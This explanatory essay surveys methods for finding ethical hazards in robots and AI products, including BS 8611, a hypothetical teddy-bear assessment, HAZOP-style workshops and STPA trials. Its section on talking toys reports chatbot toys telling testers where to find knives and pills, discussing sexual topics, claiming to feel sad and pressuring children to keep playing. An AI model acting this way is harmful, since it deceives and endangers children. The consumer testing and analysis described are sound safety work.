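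Barriers add protection in layers, and they work best when the failure of one doesn't disable the next. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments but lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a ship that a risk analysis showed to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, because the analysis might be wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a case that supports him. The manufacturer of an aircraft battery had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

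On a neonatal ward, the other barrier is the nurses and doctors, who check infants anyway and can notice an infection that the tool misses. That barrier remains independent only as long as the hospital doesn't use the tool as a reason to check less often. Hansson mentions research showing that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, and he says that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to reactions like this in advance. The tool's designers could at least make it a condition of use that the ward keeps its normal schedule of checks, as a ship keeps its lifeboats, even if the tool's accuracy appears to make the schedule wasteful.

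Safe fail means that when something goes wrong, the system moves to a harmless state. Hansson's examples include the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. After a fault, MammoBot must move to a predefined position with low force and low rigidity. Stopping is usually safe for a robot, but it is safe for a warning tool only if people know the tool has stopped, because a tool that stops silently looks like one with nothing to report. So the sepsis tool should alert staff when it loses its data, and the ward should have a procedure for working without it. This hazard ranked last of the three in the hypothetical FMEA.

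Procedural safeguards, such as training, instructions and warnings, depend on people doing the right thing every time. For the errors they expected, Stefanakos and colleagues preferred enforced sequences and waiting periods to training alone, so that a hurried radiographer can't skip a step. Sometimes, though, a warning is the only safeguard left. If the sepsis tool misses more infections in one ethnic group and the developers can't find enough data to correct the model, they could lower the threshold for that group, which would mean sorting infants by ethnicity and giving more needless tests to some than to others. They could withhold the tool from everyone, including the infants it would have helped. Or they could tell clinicians that it is less reliable for these infants, which helps only if the clinicians remember.

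## How ethical hazards are looked for

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA give a team a procedure for searching a design, but the team still has to decide which harms to look for. Rismani and colleagues needed the existing literature on AI harms to think of the less familiar ones.

### BS 8611

Robot designers have had a catalogue of ethical harms since 2016, when the British national standards body, BSI, published *Robots and robotic devices*, better known as BS 8611. According to *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020), it was almost certainly the first robotics standard to deal explicitly with ethics.

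The definitions follow the pattern of safety engineering. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

These definitions are looser than the engineers' own. Something "likely to compromise" well-being sounds more like a hazard than a harm. Engineers also combine a harm's likelihood with its severity. BSI's wording attaches severity to the exposure instead, which gives a designer little help in weighing a rare, terrible harm against a common, mild one. And because the first definition depends on well-being, it isn't clear that it covers someone who never finds out that a system treated her unfairly. A designer who wants to include her has to read "societal"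 broadly.

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction, loss of trust, loss of employment, and anthropomorphisation, which means treating a machine as if it were a person. For each hazard, it gives designers advice on reducing the risk and suggests ways to check that this has worked. BS 8611 is guidance, not a code of practice.

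The current edition of BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* replaced the first in March 2023. BSI revised one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks, and otherwise made editorial corrections. The current edition also explains that physical hazards imply ethical ones, but leaves physical safety to existing standards.

The 2016 edition has a clause headed "Ethical risk assessment", so designers know they are supposed to look for hazards. Menon, Rainer and colleagues observe in *X-HAZOP* that BS 8611 and a 2024 standard on machines that imitate empathy both list ethical hazards and stress the importance of identifying them, but include no process for doing so. Teams therefore improvise, and Menon and Rainer (2025) point out in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* that the result depends mostly on who takes part. A team can go down the list and ask whether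 its robot could cause each hazard, but a hazard that isn't on the list will come up only if someone happens to think of it.

### RoboTed, an imagined teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle, roboticists in Bristol, wanted to show designers what an ethical risk assessment looks like. They describe it as an ordinary safety risk assessment that covers a wider range of harms. A team identifies hazards, judges how serious each risk is, and decides how to reduce it. Winfield and Winkle note that research ethics committees already do something similar, but that nobody had extended the safety assessment of intelligent machines in this way.

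RoboTed is an imaginary smart teddy bear, invented as a product to assess. It was inspired by the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* but is much closer to what a company could build. It learns its owner's face and name and turns towards her. It responds to hugs and tickles, sings songs, and tells stories that the child can interrupt with questions. Parents can also use it as a child minder, to listen, watch and speak through it from elsewhere. It has cameras for eyes, motors that let it shuffle and crawl, and a Wi-Fi connection to speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud.

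Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards and proposed a change for each.

| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | It makes a noise as it crawls |
| Battery | A faulty battery overheats or catches fire | Medium | Ordinary rechargeable batteries instead of lithium-ion |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | The bear sometimes "needs to sleep" |
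| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notice when child-minder mode starts; parents speak in their own voices |
| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind the child | High | No child-minder function |
| Uncanny valley | The child is afraid of something almost lifelike | Low | A cartoon voice; early trials with children |
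| Weak security | Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Privacy | Thieves get pictures and recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data, with a way to audit it |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can work out what caused an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |
| Unsustainable materials | Manufacture uses high-carbon materials | Medium | Sustainable fur; less plastic |
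| Unrepairability | One fault ends the bear's life | Medium | Replaceable parts, above all the battery |
| Unrecyclability | Old bears go to landfill | Medium | Parts that are easy to recycle |

Five of these hazards are not in BS 8611: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. The standard's list was a useful start, but the two of them had to identify these five themselves.

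The most drastic change was to remove the child minder, one of the bear's five functions. Winfield and Winkle judged that parents might rely on it so heavily, and with such bad consequences, that the bear shouldn't have it. This is inherently safe design, the option that engineers try first. Removing the function also eliminates most of the hazard in the row above, that a child might not know whether her parents are listening through the bear. She might tell it a secret when they are, or, when they aren't, confide something she hopes they will hear because she is too embarrassed to tell them directly.

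Other changes are less convincing. Even if the chatbot never tells the child that it likes her, the specification still requires the bear to learn her name, turn its face to her and respond when she hugs it. A small child could easily conclude from this behaviour that the bear has feelings. The privacy change also conflicts with the data logger. Winfield and Winkle would delete personal data from the cloud as soon as the bear had used it, but the logger would hold the last few hours of the bear's actions and responses. They limit the danger by keeping the log inside the bear, though someone who got hold of the bear and broke into the log could still learn a good deal about the child's day.

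Each hazard gets a single rough level, which Winfield and Winkle introduce as the likelihood of the risk, so the severity of the harm has no score of its own. They clearly considered severity, though, since they removed the child minder partly because of the consequences. They acknowledge that nobody has an agreed way to measure something like over-trust, and that a person's culture may affect how vulnerable they are. They therefore advise designers not to rely on their own judgement but to consult a wide range of possible users, with help from psychologists or social scientists. They also recommend repeating the assessment throughout the product's life, since a subjective process can't guarantee that a team has found every risk.

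### What happened when real talking toys went on sale

RoboTed never existed, so its designers could not learn whether they had worried about the right things. Five years later, shops were selling toys quite like it. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested some of them for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that was publishing its 40th report on dangerous toys. They bought four toys with AI chatbots and managed to test three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection:

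- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy;
- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to the chatbot of that name;
- Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with an expressive face on a screen, a camera and facial recognition.

Winfield and Winkle's psychological hazards turned up in the products almost as they had described them. They had feared obsessive play, and Miko 3 rewarded children with "gems" for playing every day. When a researcher told it that she was leaving, it sometimes objected, and when another said he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok also sometimes proposed a new game instead of saying goodbye. None of the three toys had the built-in limit that Winfield and Winkle had suggested. Miko's maker advertised screen-time limits for parents who paid for a subscription. The researchers set a limit of 30 minutes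 a day with a break every 15 minutes, but the robot kept going because the limits applied only to part of the phone app. In one week the app also reported 19 minutes of use when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour.

The deception hazard was just as clear. When the researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would be very sad and that the researcher meant a lot to it. RoboTed's rule against language that suggests feelings would have prohibited this answer.

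The toys had different privacy and security problems. Grok recorded whenever it was on, and it surprised the researchers by joining a conversation that didn't involve it. Miko's privacy policy allowed the company to keep biometric data, such as facial scans, for up to three years. The researchers found no published information from FoloToy about what data its bear, Kumma, collected. FoloToy didn't ask for a parent's consent before the bear started recording, although American law requires this, and setting up the bear required connecting to an unsecured hotspot.

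Parents could get no record of what the Kumma bear had said. Curio did better, giving parents full transcripts of a child's conversations, which it kept for 90 days. But the transcripts bring back a hazard that Winfield and Winkle had wanted to remove, because a child may talk to the rocket believing that her parents will never know.

Some of this foresight came from past experience. Mattel sold a talking doll, Hello Barbie, from 2015 and later withdrew it after a public outcry over hacking and privacy, so anyone assessing a connected toy in 2020 had a precedent. Anticipating addiction and deception was more impressive. Winfield and Winkle took these hazards from academic papers on robots in child care (2010) and aged care (2006), published long before a company could put a fluent chatbot in a $99 bear.

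They missed the hazard that made the news, what the toy might tell a child. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When the researchers switched it to a Mistral model, it described how to light a match. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexually explicit topics and brought up some the researchers had not mentioned. The other two toys mostly refused such questions or told the user to ask an adult, though Miko 3 suggested where to look for matches when the user's age was set to 5.

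None of RoboTed's 13 hazards concerns this. The only limit Winfield and Winkle put on the bear's speech was about feelings. Yet they could have seen the problem from their own specification, in which a child interrupts stories with questions and a chatbot in the cloud answers them. They probably overlooked it partly because earlier talking toys gave little warning of it. Hello Barbie's makers knew everything it could say, because it chose from thousands of prewritten lines.

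Winfield and Winkle also missed hazards that come from how companies do business with each other and with families. The privacy hazard they listed for RoboTed was theft, but much of what PIRG found was companies sharing children's information. Curio's fine print named four outside companies that might hold a child's information, and Miko's policy allowed sharing with advertising partners that it didn't name. Miko 3 also suggested things for children to do next, which sometimes included videos that required a $14.99-a-month subscription. BS 8611 has a group of commercial and financial hazards, but Winfield and Winkle sorted RoboTed's hazards under physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental headings. A commercial heading might have prompted them to ask how the bear's maker would earn money and who supplied the chatbot. OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 was allowed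 to use its models, while other companies were building those models into toys for much younger children.

PIRG's tests have limits as evidence. The testers were adults, and some of them pressed the toys persistently on subjects that few small children would raise, as Murray and colleagues concede. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times. The tests therefore show what the toys could say, but not how often a child would hear it or how it would affect her. PIRG also did not check these toys for most of RoboTed's physical and environmental hazards. It would be unfair to treat RoboTed as a full assessment that failed, since two people wrote it as an illustration and nobody was about to sell the bear.

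Within days of the publicity, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy took Kumma off sale, and on 25 November it announced that it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safety systems and was gradually resuming sales. It is unclear which chatbot the bear used after that. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that FoloToy's website now named Coze, a product of the Chinese company ByteDance, while Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that OpenAI seemed to have restored FoloToy's access. Both may be true, since Kumma's owners had been able to choose between models.

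PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026. Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, and parents could now switch off Miko 3's chatbot, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. But the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives and gave sexually explicit information, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave explicit answers for the second year running. In CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, a PIRG associate said that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous objects. Publicity seems to have improved some of the toys that PIRG had named, while companies it hadn't named sold products with the same faults. By then, unsuitable answers were a known hazard that anyone assessing a talking toy could have checked for first.

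### A disinfection robot in a hospital

A team assessing a real robot has to deal with the people who will work beside it. McGinn, Scott and colleagues, including Winfield, did this when they introduced a disinfection robot to the radiology department of a European hospital (*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, 2023).

The team assessing a hospital robot used two tools in turn. The first was an ethics canvas, a worksheet for recording whom a technology will affect and how. With it they identified 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the people involved, and 11 ways its failure or misuse could affect the hospital's service. From these they drew eight measures to reduce harm. They then carried out an ethical risk assessment based on BS 8611, identified nine risks they considered highly likely to occur, and proposed eight more measures.

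McGinn and colleagues concluded that the tools complement each other, with the canvas encouraging critical thinking from the bottom up and the risk assessment giving a broader, more objective view from the top down. "Objective" seems too strong, since Winfield and Winkle had called the risk assessment method subjective. The risk assessment did produce eight measures that the team had not drawn from the canvas, which is some evidence for using both. But the same people used both tools, and they had already spent a long time thinking about the robot before the risk assessment. A second session with the canvas might also have given them new ideas.

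Sixty effects led to eight measures, and some of those effects may have been benefits or harmless changes, so the canvas probably did more to widen the team's view than to find faults. The 16 measures are those the researchers identified and proposed. Their number doesn't show how many changed the robot or the department's routine, or whether the staff and patients were better off.

### X-HAZOP and its workshops

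Menon and colleagues set out to supply the procedure they found lacking in BS 8611, and to make it one that people without technical training could take part in. Many of the intended users of assistive robots are old, frail or ill, and have often had little say in technology before. Asking them to read an engineering specification would exclude them again.

X-HAZOP is a family of techniques based on HAZOP, two of which have been developed. In CHAZOP (creative HAZOP), a group improves a written account of a robot, such as a short story about someone using it, until ordinary readers can follow it. In EHAZOP (ethical HAZOP), a group uses that account to look for ethical hazards.

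EHAZOP has eight guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, DIFFERENT, IN ADDITION and NEVER. In an ordinary HAZOP, the team asks how a function could depart from what its designers intended, but an EHAZOP team asks how it could depart from what the user expects, because a robot can do what its designers intended and still shock the person who lives with it. The team applies a guide word to one of the robot's functions, to its physical design, or to how much it does without asking, to form a question such as "What if the robot did this EARLIER than the user expects?" or "What if it had LESS autonomy than the user thinks?" The team then discusses whether anyone could come to ethical harm in that situation.

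Menon and colleagues gave their workshops three functions to examine. The robot reminds the user to take medicine at a set time. It monitors her expressions and activity, and if it detects that she is lonely, it offers to set up a video call with a relative. When she hasn't moved for a while, it suggests stretching exercises, watches her do them and gives feedback. Here are some situations the first workshop came up with.

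| Feature | Guide word | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | MORE | The robot is wrong about her mood, and she starts to doubt her own feelings | Erosion of confidence |
| Video calls | MORE, with autonomy | The robot has learned when she dislikes monitoring, so she believes it is watching when it isn't | Deception |
| Video calls | OPPOSITE | Her culture values periods of seclusion, and the robot treats them as a problem | Lack of respect for cultural diversity |
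| Exercise coaching | MORE | After long spells of instruction she sees the robot as an authority | Dehumanisation |
| Physical design | OPPOSITE | She assumes that the robot sees and hears through its "eyes" and "ears", but the sensors are elsewhere | Deception |

The last row shows what the method can do. A designer deciding where to put a camera thinks about its field of view. The question about expectations leads the designer to consider that the user may turn the robot's face to the wall for privacy while the camera still has her in view.

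The first workshop took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, with a humanoid robot called ARI. Five adults took part, three in the house and two online. They had time for only some of the guide words and two of the three functions, as well as the robot's physical design. They recorded 21 hazards, counting the same kind of hazard again when it arose from a different feature. The X-HAZOP paper describes the five as university researchers with varied backgrounds and an interest in taking part, but *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) identifies them as its own authors. All five said afterwards that they felt positive about the method and would use it again. *EHAZOP* acknowledges that their double role as participants and authors may have introduced bias.

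For the second workshop, the researchers took a smaller robot, Pepper, to a girls' school in Hatfield, where 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 spent half a day on the same three functions. They chose the school partly because it had already organised an event on computer ethics for the class. The pupils' views are better evidence than the researchers' own, since the pupils had no stake in the method. But few people that age need a robot to remind them to take their medicine or to notice that they are lonely. The project was prompted by the absence of frail or ill people from design, and neither workshop included them.

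Together the two workshops produced a list of 16 hazards, most of which were already in BS 8611. Three were new: erosion of confidence, lack of associative control, and cultural flattening. Lack of associative control means that the robot changes what an activity means to the user. If it always suggests calling a relative when she feels bad, she may come to think of company as a kind of medicine. Cultural flattening happens when the user takes the robot's prompts as the way people ought to live and gradually loses touch with her own culture. The standard's 20 headings would probably not have led anyone to these three hazards, but they are conjectures. No one has observed a robot's user losing confidence in her own feelings in this way, and a workshop that rewards imagination has no step for discarding hazards that will never happen.

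Of the pupils who answered the relevant question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP, and they named dehumanisation, cultural flattening and lack of privacy. Most of the adults, however, thought they could have found the privacy hazard without the method. Both groups may be right, since a robot that watches your face raises an obvious privacy question for a robotics researcher and perhaps a less obvious one for a 13-year-old. The 75% therefore reflects how much the pupils already knew as well as how much the method helped. It also measures only their belief, after an enjoyable half-day, about what they would have done without the method.

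The pupils were more positive about working as a team (97%) than about the structure of the "what if?" questions (85%). Participants in all the workshops found the discussion that followed the guide words more useful than the guide words themselves, which Menon and colleagues take as a reason for the facilitator to step back and take notes later in a session. But any group of curious people may be able to find many of the same hazards in an afternoon with a robot. Researchers could test this by giving some groups the guide words, some only the list in BS 8611 and some neither, then having people judge the hazards without knowing which group found them. Nobody has done this for EHAZOP. Menon and colleagues regard the workshops as proof of concept, with too few participants for statistical significance, and plan longer ones with a wider range of people.

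The evidence for CHAZOP is weaker still. About ten people who wrote fiction, professionally or for pleasure, tried it in two workshops at an arts centre in Belfast. They applied guide words such as TOO MUCH and LATE to the plot, characters and themes of their own work, and they liked the method. Only four people rated whether CHAZOP helped them write accessible texts, with an average agreement of 87.5%. No other group went on to assess a robot described in these texts, so nobody has yet tried the whole procedure, from written account to list of hazards.

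A talking teddy bear would be a hard test for EHAZOP, because the method depends on what the user expects. If a five-year-old asks the bear where the matches are and it tells her, she gets an answer, as she expected, so no guide word applies. The method reveals the hazard only if the group also counts her parents as users and asks what they expect. Menon and colleagues do note that a robot can have many users who interact with it in different ways. A team that included a parent would probably think of the matches within minutes, even without a guide word.

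## Trials of safety methods on the social risks of AI products

Large AI companies employ people to look for social and ethical risks in their products. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 such people at six companies between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine advised product teams or reviewed their systems, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer asked how they assessed risks, then introduced FMEA and STPA and asked for their views on both methods.

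### How practitioners were already assessing risks

The practitioners defined what they were looking for differently. They mainly described harm to users and society, but some started from their company's published AI principles and a few from human rights. One product manager said that sociologists think about harm while engineers think about failure. The practitioners wanted clearer definitions, though many also valued some looseness when assessing a new kind of technology.

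An assessment usually began with a list of possible harms, which people drew up alone or, when they could, with colleagues from other disciplines. To make the list, they read about related technologies and imagined best and worst cases. Engineers ran tests, such as comparing results for different groups of people or trying to provoke bad outputs. Some managers questioned product teams about how they worked. So these companies were already trying to anticipate harm, though without a standard procedure. Participants said that after a launch they had no rigorous way to find problems unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

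Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but where a review was optional, some teams skipped it. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and the people who found a risk often had no authority to make anyone fix it. One research manager had only a month to build a dataset for testing a product, and worried that the test words would reflect the biases of the people who chose them. Participants wanted to involve people from affected communities, but companies did not reward the time it took to find them and explain the project. Participants were also often deeply uncertain about the future. One research scientist could not say whether a serious concern was 10% or 90% likely to come true, which makes it hard to assign the occurrence score an FMEA requires.

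### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing each. Participants liked the structure of both. They accepted FMEA more easily because it resembled exercises that some of them already did. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what those people value, but they found it less familiar and expected it to need more cooperation between teams.

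Participants also saw problems. FMEA gave them little help in thinking about how people would use a system, or in deciding whether an "effect" meant an effect on the company, its users or society. Nobody could easily list the functions of a large model, because these are spread throughout it. An ethicist said that STPA's control loops describe social relations badly, a limit that PHASE later acknowledged. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a chatbot or image generator with no defined use. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Others would consider STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of its results.

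The participants' praise for FMEA and STPA is weak evidence of the methods' value. Participants had no expertise in safety engineering, and after five minutes almost any orderly procedure would probably look better than an improvised one. Nobody asked them to compare FMEA or STPA with other structured methods that some already used, such as human rights impact assessments. Their objections about incentives and staffing deserve more weight because they were describing companies they knew well. Most participants came from large multinationals in North America, so smaller firms might have different problems.

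Rismani and colleagues point out a limit of FMEA and STPA that better incentives would not remove. A company that applied either method to software that classifies people by gender might make the software slightly safer, but it could not use the method to decide whether to automate the classification at all.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, the same group (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) then tried the methods on an image generator that professional artists use, a case that reappeared in PHASE. They did one FMEA and one STPA at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures, and a filmmaker's use of the finished tool to make a storyboard for a client.

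| Stage | Failures found by FMEA | Unsafe control actions found by STPA | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text also removes new English words | The responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining models | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | New prompt filters are not ready when the product launches |
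| Use by the filmmaker | 11 | 9 | The artist cannot enter prompts in a native language | The client explains the requirements too late |

The removal of new English words from training data shows how a technical fault can become an ethical one. The developers want to train on English text, so they filter out everything else. But new English words often come from marginalised groups, and a filter may not recognise them as English. The model then never learns those words, so the tool fails to interpret them when artists from those groups use them. Both methods found this failure, and Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of it in image generators.

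The methods differed more in what they revealed about the developers. FMEA was good at finding filters that removed too much, too little or the wrong thing. STPA also examined what one team had to tell another. In the combined product, for example, the product team adjusted the image model but never saw what the picture filter caught, because another team had designed the filter. The product team could keep setting the model's limits wrongly without finding out. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with STPA, since relations between teams are harder to change later than a single component.

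The counts are less informative. Each method produced 47 items across the three stages, but the lists were not meant to be complete, and largely the same people made both using the same information. The first author led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors gave feedback. Four members of the group had used FMEA and STPA in training or industry, but nobody in the group had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They analysed a plausible product rather than a particular company's, basing it on interviews with developers and evaluators, workshops with artists, and public documentation of an image model.

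Rismani and colleagues emphasise that they found ethical risks without altering either method. The steps were unchanged, but the information that went into them was unusual for safety engineering. At the workshops, a researcher presented a classification of social harms and led a discussion of what the artists feared. The losses in the STPA came partly from what the artists said they valued. As with PHASE, the ethical content came from outside the method. The study does show that once a team has ethical concerns, FMEA and STPA can turn them into specific faults that an identifiable person could fix.

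### Letting a language model do the legwork

Few teams making ordinary software will spend 60 hours on hazard analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that developers use a language model to do much of a modified STPA, with people making the decisions. Their example is modelled on an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails using data from the company AllTrails. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked as follows:

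1. From a description of the application, the model suggested people and organisations it might affect, including indirect ones such as local businesses. The list came to 20.
2. For each of these, the model suggested what they valued and how they could lose it, which gave 145 losses.
3. For each loss, it suggested hazards. This produced 1,159, which the model merged into 50 while a person checked that the groupings were sensible.
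4. For each hazard they pursued, the model suggested 10 to 15 safeguards. The researchers chose and combined some of these, and drew the resulting control structure.
5. They used STPA's checklist to ask how a safeguard could itself go wrong, then revised the design.

The hazard search took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. In the last step, they realised that nobody was required to look at the dashboard they had planned for monitoring the assistant, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

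The example also shows how a long list of hazards can lead people to overlook serious ones. The researchers designed safeguards for three hazards: poor personalisation, no dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent to data collection. They designed none for dangerous trails, the hazard most likely to kill someone. The paper is meant to illustrate a process, so this choice may not reflect their view of what matters. But STPA does not rank hazards, and with 1,159 of them, choosing becomes the hard part. The researchers also suggested connecting users' social media or fitness accounts to improve recommendations, which they praised as easy and potentially effective. That would give the system a record of where people go and how fit they are, a privacy hazard that would also need analysis.

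Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too much on the model or do a more superficial analysis than an expert would. The model may also have the same blind spots as the developers. It starts from their description of the application, so if they forget to mention that schools will use it, the model's output may leave out harms to children. The developers and the model also both rely mostly on hazards that someone has already written about. Suppose that a team would find 60% of a product's real hazards and a model would find 50%. If the two miss hazards independently, together they miss 40% of 50%, or 20%, and find 80%. If the team would have found everything the model finds, together they find only 60%.

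Using an AI can even leave the team worse off. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that people who start from an AI's draft think less widely than they would alone, spend their time checking what the draft contains instead of looking for what it lacks, and doubt any hazard the AI did not mention. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes also allow less time for the whole job. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply, so if each reduced a team's ability to find hazards to 80% of what it was, the team would be left with about 41%. In Siddique's example of a care robot for old people, an AI that knows the general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures, and the reviewers might then never think about how someone with dementia would respond to the robot.

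Siddique suggests that people do their own analysis first and then ask the AI to find gaps, or that people and the AI work separately and combine the results. This is sensible and easy to do, but the argument is theoretical, and the claim that 60 to 70% of effort goes to checking is Siddique's estimate. Siddique also assumes that a competent analyst would otherwise have done the job. The developers of a hiking assistant would probably have done no hazard analysis, and for them a mediocre list from an AI may be better than nothing.

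Tests of the models themselves suggest that they still need supervision. Siddique cites one study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed, and another in which only 19 to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four leading models were valid. The newest study, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine frontier models on 3,000 cases from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly but were poor at assigning the official risk class. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that averages accuracy over all the classes. They left out critical details of the driving situation and misjudged controllability, which is how far people could still avoid the harm. Mistakes about deception or loss of dignity would be harder to notice, because nobody could easily assemble a similar set of cases to check the models' answers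 against.

### Asking outsiders to draw the map

Another response to blind spots is to involve people who don't work on the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried this with Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote from the benefits law and does not learn from data. A caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms.

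Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. The researchers gave them a large printed map of the system, based mostly on the register, and asked them to correct and extend it. The researchers then combined the six maps and did the STPA themselves.

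Municipal staff expanded the map to include the politicians who commission and approve such systems. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked who had carried out the risk assessments, since the register recorded little more than that they had taken place. Ombudsman staff contributed least. They cared more about how a decision affects a citizen than how the system works, and one remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

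These contributions fed into a chain of loss scenarios. An ombudsman's researcher pointed out that a citizen's official record might be out of date. Avola then gives the wrong answer, and the caseworker accepts it because the program seems only to apply the law. The citizen loses the benefit and complains. If the city handles each complaint separately, nobody notices that the error keeps recurring, and the developers aren't told to correct it. The citizen goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the city tested the rules. The city's own assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them. In response to the form's question about how it measures errors, the city wrote that they are too marginal to quantify.

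This goes well beyond the program, which could work exactly as written throughout. De Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants helped them find hazards they could not have seen from the register alone. That is probably right, but the register alone is a weak comparison. The researchers had also interviewed staff and read the city's unpublished assessment, which was the source of the weak answers about testing and errors. Learning what the participants added would require giving the same documents to a second team of analysts working without participants.

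The participants were only partly outsiders. No welfare applicants or caseworkers took part. The researchers deliberately chose intermediaries because they know the system well enough to challenge it and deal with the people it affects. That makes the workshop practical, but an applicant might have described something that no ombudsman hears about, such as giving up before making a complaint. Avola was already in use, so the study shows how outsiders can help examine a running system. A team designing a new system would have no register entry or complaints procedure to map.

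### From hazards to measurements

After identifying a hazard, a team needs a way to tell whether the system is entering it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on whether AI systems follow ethical principles. For each measure, they asked which part of the system it examines, which attribute of that part it captures, and what hazard and harm it could signal.

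A bank's lending model shows how these concepts fit together. The attribute is the distribution of approvals between groups. A common measure divides the approval rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group. If the bank approves 42% of one group and 60% of the other, the result is 0.7. The criterion is the threshold for what is unacceptable, and a widely used rule of thumb sets it at anything below 0.8. The bank's system is therefore in a hazardous state, in which one group systematically gets fewer loans. The harm is the effect on a family that should have received a loan but did not.

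Most of the measures do not supply this whole chain. Only 27% came with an explicit criterion, so a developer using one of the others would not know which results should cause concern. Most examined the model or its output, and few examined how parts of a system interact, where the image-generator study and the Avola study found many of their hazards. No one had traced any of these component measurements to a harm that users later experienced. Except in some work on energy use and emissions, the measurements were mostly taken once, though many of the harms build up over time.

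The measures also cluster around a few subjects. About 90% concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest cover dignity, autonomy, responsibility and several other principles. Rismani and colleagues found no measure for violence that technology makes easier, although non-consensual sexual images were among the known dangers in their image-generator study. They found measures of some harms to society as a whole, covering environmental damage and how well people can understand a system, but none of cultural, economic or political harm.

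These gaps partly reflect where the researchers looked. They covered academic computing papers, finished collecting them in February 2024, and left out robots and other physical systems. Companies' private tests and newer evaluations of chatbots would therefore not appear. Assigning a hazard and a harm to each measure also took judgement, most of it by the lead author. A measure can still be useful without being traced to harm every time. Engineers can check the load on a bridge without counting deaths because they know from tests and past collapses what happens when the load is too high. For most of the ethics measures, nobody has established a similar link to harm.

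### No comparison of products

None of these studies compared products built with hazard analysis to products built without it. The practitioners gave opinions after short introductions. The image generator was a composite, the trail assistant was an illustrative example, and Avola was in use before the analysis began. The studies show that FMEA and STPA can produce plausible lists of ethical hazards, but give no evidence that making these lists reduced discrimination, deception or loss of privacy.

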